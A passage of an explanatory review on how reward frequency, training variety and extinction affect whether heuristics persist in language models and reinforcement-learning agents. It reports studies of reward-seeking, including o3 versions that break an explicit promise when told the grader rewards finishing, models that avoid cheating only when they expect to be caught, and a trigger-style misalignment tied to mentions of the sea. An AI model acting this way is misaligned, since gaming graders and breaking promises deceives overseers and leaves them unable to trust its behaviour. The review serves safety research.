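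If the alternatives earn no reward, the basic policy-gradient rule strengthens agreeing and the shortcut at the same average speed per prompt, because agreeing earns a tenth of the reward on every prompt and the shortcut earns the full reward on a tenth of them. If the designer then changes the rewards so that both heuristics earn nothing and something else earns 1, the shortcut takes ten times as many prompts to remove, because only a tenth of the prompts can correct it. The difference disappears if the designer counts, for each heuristic, only the prompts on which it applies.

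If a heuristic is triggered rarely enough, training may never correct it. Soubki and colleagues used 1,600 questions in each run of their experiment with suggested answers. If one question in 10,000 triggers a heuristic, a run that long has about an 85 percent chance of never triggering it. In their simulation, a training step changed the network's behavior only on the prompts in that step, so a heuristic tied to any other prompt did not change.

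Real networks use the same weights for many prompts, so a correction on one prompt can carry over to others. *Physics of RL*, which presents a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning, assumes that this transfer is larger between more similar environments. If so, corrections may not reach a heuristic whose trigger is unlike anything else in training. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes a model trained on both harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It generally behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea.

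A heuristic is slow to learn and slow to remove when the network rarely has occasion to use it. Rare occasions should therefore cause the most trouble when they were common while the network was learning the heuristic and became rare afterward. The network might also have acquired the heuristic from the text it learned to predict before reinforcement learning began. In either case, a designer who saw in the training record that the heuristic had seldom been rewarded lately could wrongly conclude that irregular reward had made it durable. The designer could check whether the rarity of occasions was the real cause by training the network on prompts written to trigger the heuristic, which should remove it about as fast as any other heuristic of the same strength.

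### Networks that remember recent rewards

All these calculations describe changes in the weights. A network with memory can also change its behavior while its weights stay the same. For example, a language model can do this if its input includes the results of its earlier attempts.

Suppose a designer trains such a network on thousands of short games. In each game, the network can press a risky button that gives 1 point with a fixed probability, or a safe button that always gives 0.05 points. In some games, the risky button stops giving points without any signal. A network that always pressed the same button would waste many turns, so training would favor one that used its recent results to decide when to switch. It could learn to treat a run of missing rewards as weaker evidence of a change when rewards were rare to begin with, as some psychologists think animals do.

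As in the earlier calculation for animals, suppose the network initially assigns a 1 percent probability to the rewards having ended. It also has an accurate estimate of how often the risky button used to give rewards, and it keeps pressing that button as long as the next press is worth more than 0.05 points on average.

| Earlier chance of a payoff | Misses in a row before switching | Expected rewards missed |
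|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 26 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 44 | 4.4 |
| 6% | 49 | 2.9 |
| 5.1% | 14 | 0.7 |

As the reward rate falls from 100 to 6 percent, the network persists for more presses, which is a PREE. The effect reverses in the last row, because a button rewarded 5.1 percent of the time is barely better than the safe one, and a small drop in its expected value makes the network switch. Persistence measured in missed rewards, rather than presses, is lowest at this rate.

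This kind of persistence does not make the heuristic harder to remove from the weights. When the next episode begins with an empty memory, the network goes back to the risky button as readily as before. A researcher who counted only the presses in one episode could mistake a sensible inference for an ingrained habit. Testing the network again with its memory erased would distinguish the two.

The effect also depends on the training. If the risky button never stopped giving rewards during training, nothing would have taught the network what a long run of misses means, and its response to one is hard to predict. If the safe button gave no reward and pressing carried no penalty, training would not favor switching, even when the network correctly inferred that the rewards were over. A network that learned to infer the end of reward could track each button separately, and might then show the PREE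 for two buttons in the same episode, as Rescorla's pigeons did for two signals.

### Varied training and general strategies

A narrow heuristic also has to compete with strategies that work in many situations. *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes one such strategy, reward-seeking, more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying which training pressures, possibly including diversity, make a trait of a model more common. It could in principle show whether a heuristic is spreading because it increases reward or for some other reason.

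Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines a reward-seeking model as one that actively reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Such a model might decline to cheat on a programming test only because it expects a grader to catch the cheating. Turner argued in 2022 that a network would learn heuristics for its tasks before any about reward. But language models have already learned about reward from text when reinforcement learning begins, and Turner has since accepted that training could reinforce reasoning about reward from the start.

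*Physics of RL* shows how variety could have this effect. In its toy model, a network handles each attempt at a task either by reasoning about reward or by using a local heuristic, and it improves at whichever approach it uses. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it works better from the start and the heuristic does not improve too quickly, or if the network improves at reward-seeking much faster than at the heuristic. With many environments, improvements in reward-seeking can carry over from one to the next and add up. The less likely reward-seeking is at first, the more environments it needs to win.

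The model is built on the assumption that getting better at the local heuristic does not help with reward-seeking at all, which is unlikely in practice. Variety should also improve other general skills, such as arithmetic. The evidence that training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI reported an increase in reward-seeking, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3.

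For a fixed number of attempts, adding environments would give a heuristic that works in only one of them fewer chances to earn reward. If a designer divides 10,000 attempts equally among 10 environments, the heuristic can earn reward on 1,000 of them. With 1,000 environments, that falls to 10, while a strategy that works everywhere can still earn reward on all 10,000. Lambert puts the number of environments in current training of AI agents at around a million, so the reduction could be considerable.

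Dilution should make a narrow heuristic harder to learn, but it also leaves few chances to correct one that the network has already learned. The heuristic could survive for this reason even if it had always been reliably rewarded. A general strategy, such as reasoning about what graders want, might also hide the heuristic. The network could stop using it wherever it expects a penalty, so the rewards would do little to weaken it, and it could reappear in a situation where the network does not reason this way.

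## What have experiments with artificial learners shown?

To test directly whether rare payoffs make a heuristic durable, a researcher would train the same heuristic in several copies of a network, each with a different payoff probability. Training would continue until every copy used the heuristic equally often, say 95 percent of the time. The researcher would then reward something else and measure how quickly each copy stopped using the heuristic.

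Equal starting strength makes the result easier to interpret. Under the basic policy-gradient rule, copies that use a heuristic equally often should stop using it equally fast, regardless of its past rewards. If the copies that were rarely rewarded kept using it longer, something beyond that rule would have to explain the difference.

Every prompt should give every copy a chance to use the heuristic, because having few chances to use it can also protect it from being unlearned. Copies that are rarely rewarded will probably need more training to reach 95 percent, so a second comparison should give all the copies the same number of updates. The last phase has to reward an alternative, since the usual training methods don't change the copies systematically when nothing earns a reward.

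No published experiment appears to have tested whether intermittent pairing makes conditioned reinforcers more durable in a language model or a deep reinforcement learning agent (one that learns through a many-layered network). A simulation in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) comes close. An agent chose between pressing a lever, which earned 1 point half the time, and leisure, which always earned 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped earning points and leisure began to earn 0.6 on average. The researchers measured how often the agent still pressed the lever after another 750 trials. They varied the amount of training, but varying the lever's probability of reward instead would make the simulation close to a direct test.

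### A small network that shows the PREE

In *Affective–associative two-process theory* (2017), Robert Lowe and colleagues built a small network to explain why some experiments find a partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE) within the same individuals and others find the reverse. The network learned how large a reward was, an estimate it never lowered, and separately learned how likely the reward was to be omitted. It used these two values to form an expectation of reward and an expectation of omission, which inhibited each other so that one usually dominated. Each expectation could become linked to a response, and a signal could also trigger a response directly.

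Lowe and colleagues simulated an experiment by Kruse and Overmier in which rats heard one of two sounds and then chose between two levers. After one sound, the correct lever, say the left, always brought food. After the other sound, the right lever was correct and brought food half the time. When the food stopped, the rats kept choosing correctly for longer after the sound that had been followed by food only half the time.

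The network did the same. In training, it learned to predict food after the reliable sound and an omission after the unreliable one, and to press left when it predicted food and right when it predicted an omission. Once the food stopped, it predicted an omission after both sounds, so it began to press right after both. Its accuracy for the reliable sound fell quickly, which Lowe and colleagues call "a sort of counterfeit extinction".

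The other experiment, by Svartdal, showed 56 students two colored lights that called for the same response. Correct responses earned positive feedback 80 percent of the time with one color and 40 percent with the other. After the feedback stopped, the students did better with the 80 percent color. In the simulation, both expectations led to the same response, so a change of expectation could not cause a wrong choice. Midway through extinction, the network was right 64 percent of the time with the 80 percent color and 58 percent with the 40 percent color.

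Several assumptions built into this network produce the PREE. When Lowe and colleagues removed the links from expectations to responses, they were left with a standard actor–critic, in which one part of the network estimates reward and another chooses actions. The connection for the reliable sound then grew to about 1.0 and the one for the unreliable sound to about 0.5, and the stronger connection lasted longer. The PREE also required the network to learn to expect omissions faster than it unlearned the links between expectations and responses. When the unlearning was faster, the PREE reversed.

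The simulation varied payoff frequency directly, so it shows that an artificial network can produce a partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE). But part of the effect came from confusion between two levers, which could not happen with only one lever. The simulation gives little reason to expect a PREE in networks that lack a separate expectation that the payoff will be omitted, unless they develop one in training.

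Later simulations do not fill the gap. The 2019 paper *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* explains the PREE by a shift in the learner's beliefs about hidden states, as the inference models of animal learning do. Other work has studied renewal in deep reinforcement learning agents. Renewal is the return of an extinguished response when the learner goes back to the original setting. *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* reproduced it in one such agent. In a 2025 successor, *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, an agent spent 200 trials in a white-lit maze with a reward in the left arm. When the light turned blue and the reward was removed, the agent soon stopped preferring the left arm. The reward had always been in the same place before then, so the experiment did not test the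 effect of irregular payoffs.

### Can random rewards strengthen a habit?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a method that grades a model's answers against one another. In one condition, each answer to a math problem had a 50 percent chance of earning a point, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy on the standard MATH-500 test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when only correct answers earned a point.

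Much of the gain seemed to come from the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were more often right, and their share rose from 65 percent to 95.6 percent after training with random rewards. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a useful tendency of this kind, gained little or got worse.

When rewards are random, GRPO tends to make a model's common choices more common, even though such rewards should push a habit up and down equally on average. This happens because GRPO usually includes clipping, which limits how far a round of updates can change the probability of each word. If the limit is 20 percent, then once a word's probability has risen or fallen by more than that, the method ignores changes that would move it further but still allows changes that would bring it back. A word that the model chooses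 90 percent of the time can never rise by 20 percent, because its probability would exceed 100 percent, so clipping only protects it from falling. A word it chooses 1 percent of the time can easily hit the upper limit, after which only decreases count.

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways and did not see the same rise in code reasoning over 650 training steps. Repeated runs without clipping improved or got worse by chance. In a 2026 revision, they named clipping as the explanation for the rise.

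Other researchers dispute this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), accuracy can improve whether that variety increases or decreases, and the prompts also matter. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math improved when it trained on math problems, but when it trained on general chat, it barely improved on the MATH test and got worse on another. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test questions that had leaked into the model's earlier training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorized shortcuts. Memorization could explain the higher test scores, but it would not explain why the model wrote more code.

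Shao and colleagues varied the probability of reward. Accuracy eventually rose by about 15 to 20 points at probabilities of 70, 50, 30 and even 0.1 percent, though at different speeds. With groups of eight answers, a probability of 0.1 percent would put a reward in only about one group in 125. At a probability of zero, nothing changed, as expected from the GRPO calculation when every answer earns the same reward.

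However, answers with code had the same chance of reward as answers without it, so the experiment did not vary how often the habit was rewarded relative to the alternatives. It also had no extinction phase. It does show that a habit can grow because it was already common, even when it does not raise the chance of reward. A designer who later found such a habit hard to remove could wrongly blame its irregular rewards. To learn whether the reward probability affects durability, a researcher could continue training each of these models with reward only for correct answers without code, and compare how quickly the code disappears.

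### Does longer training make models side with the grader?

Training may also favor reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it thinks its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

Researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

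| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed much less.

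The comparison varied the stage of training, not how often a behavior was rewarded or could occur. The increase fits the idea that training favors strategies that are rewarded in many situations, but the comparison does not test whether an irregularly rewarded strategy would last longer. The experiment also suggests that durability is hard to measure, because a set of documents changed how often the late version broke its promise without changing its rewards for doing so. If a heuristic disappears quickly when its rewards stop, it might have been weak, or the model might have kept the ability while its estimate of what the grader rewards changed.

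### What happens when training stops paying for a behavior?

Several recent studies trained a behavior and then continued training without rewarding it. None compared different reward frequencies, but they show that many other factors can affect whether the behavior persists.

*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a voice assistant that had learned to use tools, such as a calculator, while the user was still speaking. Reinforcement learning then rewarded other qualities, mainly correctness, but gave no bonus for acting early. The researchers later retrained the model with the bonus restored.

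| Behavior | Before | Without the bonus | With the bonus restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool used before the request ended, when the key name came early | 100% | 21% | 61% |
| Tools used during speech | 86% | 54% | 80% |

A missing bonus should not by itself weaken a habit, so acting early may have caused mistakes at first, in which case waiting would have earned more reward. By the end of training, though, overall accuracy was 80 percent with or without the bonus, so any such disadvantage had apparently disappeared.

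In *When to Think, When to Speak* (2026), a habit weakened much less under a similar lack of reward. Fine-tuning on examples had taught a model to alternate between private reasoning and parts of its answer. Over 400 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final result, the model alternated slightly less often but did not return to a single block of reasoning. The voice assistant's habit also came from fine-tuning on examples, so neither habit had a history of frequent or rare rewards to compare.

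A behavior can also persist because it prevents its own correction. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) trained simulated agents with distorted rewards and then removed the distortion. Agents that had learned to avoid something kept avoiding it, because the safe choice still worked and they never learned that the danger was gone. This is an extreme case of having few occasions to unlearn a habit, since the habit itself removes them.

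The amount of earlier experience can matter even when two habits look equally strong. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyze an idealized learner that chooses between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. It counts how often its environment has rewarded each and chooses in proportion to those counts. It then enters an environment that rewards only the task. If both counts start at 1, the learner behaves as follows.

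| Earlier experiences | Share that rewarded the rule | Follows the rule at the end of training | Task-only experiences until it follows the rule half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 20 |
| 100 | 90% | 89% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 800 |

For this learner, more reliable reward makes the rule last longer, contrary to the conjecture. Ten times as much experience makes the rule last ten times as long but hardly changes how often the learner follows it at first. Violations increase well before the halfway point. In the second row, the learner breaks the rule 11 percent of the time after training and 25 percent after just 20 task-only experiences. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, which likewise depended on what they retained of their earlier experience. These experiments do not show that large language models work the same way.

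Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, found a similar hidden difference in a language model, using a design close to what a direct test would need. Sheikh trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on worked solutions to math problems until they were about equally accurate. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and another saw 4,480 once each. Sheikh then trained both on everyday instructions unrelated to math. The accuracy of the copy trained on repeated solutions fell from 95.4 to 86.0 percent, while the other copy's went from 94.6 to 94.8 percent. A third copy, which revisited the same 579 problems but saw a new solution each time, also lost no accuracy.

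The copies differed in how often they saw the same text, not in how often a behavior was rewarded, and they learned by imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model usually writes new answers each time it is given a problem, so the weakness caused by repetition may matter less. But matching several networks at 95 percent would not guarantee that they were alike in other ways. One run per condition would also not be enough, because in a harsher version of the later training, the extra loss from repetition ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across runs and sets of problems.

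Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so Sheikh concluded that the later training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that lacked some of its rules. The old behavior disappeared quickly, but the information behind it remained in the models for much longer. Two heuristics that vanish equally fast could differ in how easily they return, so a direct test should also measure how fast each network relearns the heuristic.

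*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that skills survived later training better if the model had seen a little relevant data during its initial training on text. The study varied when the model saw the data, not how often a behavior earned reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) devoted 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning to rewarding traits such as honesty and caution. When they later trained it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, its behavior on alignment tests deteriorated less than that of a model that had received only standard training beforehand. However, the first model already scored higher on a test of the rewarded traits before the harmful training, at 0.607 compared with 0.406. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that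 they have not isolated the cause of the added persistence. Changing the 5 percent share would vary how often the model had occasion to show the traits, while withholding some of the rewards at random would vary how often it was rewarded for showing them.
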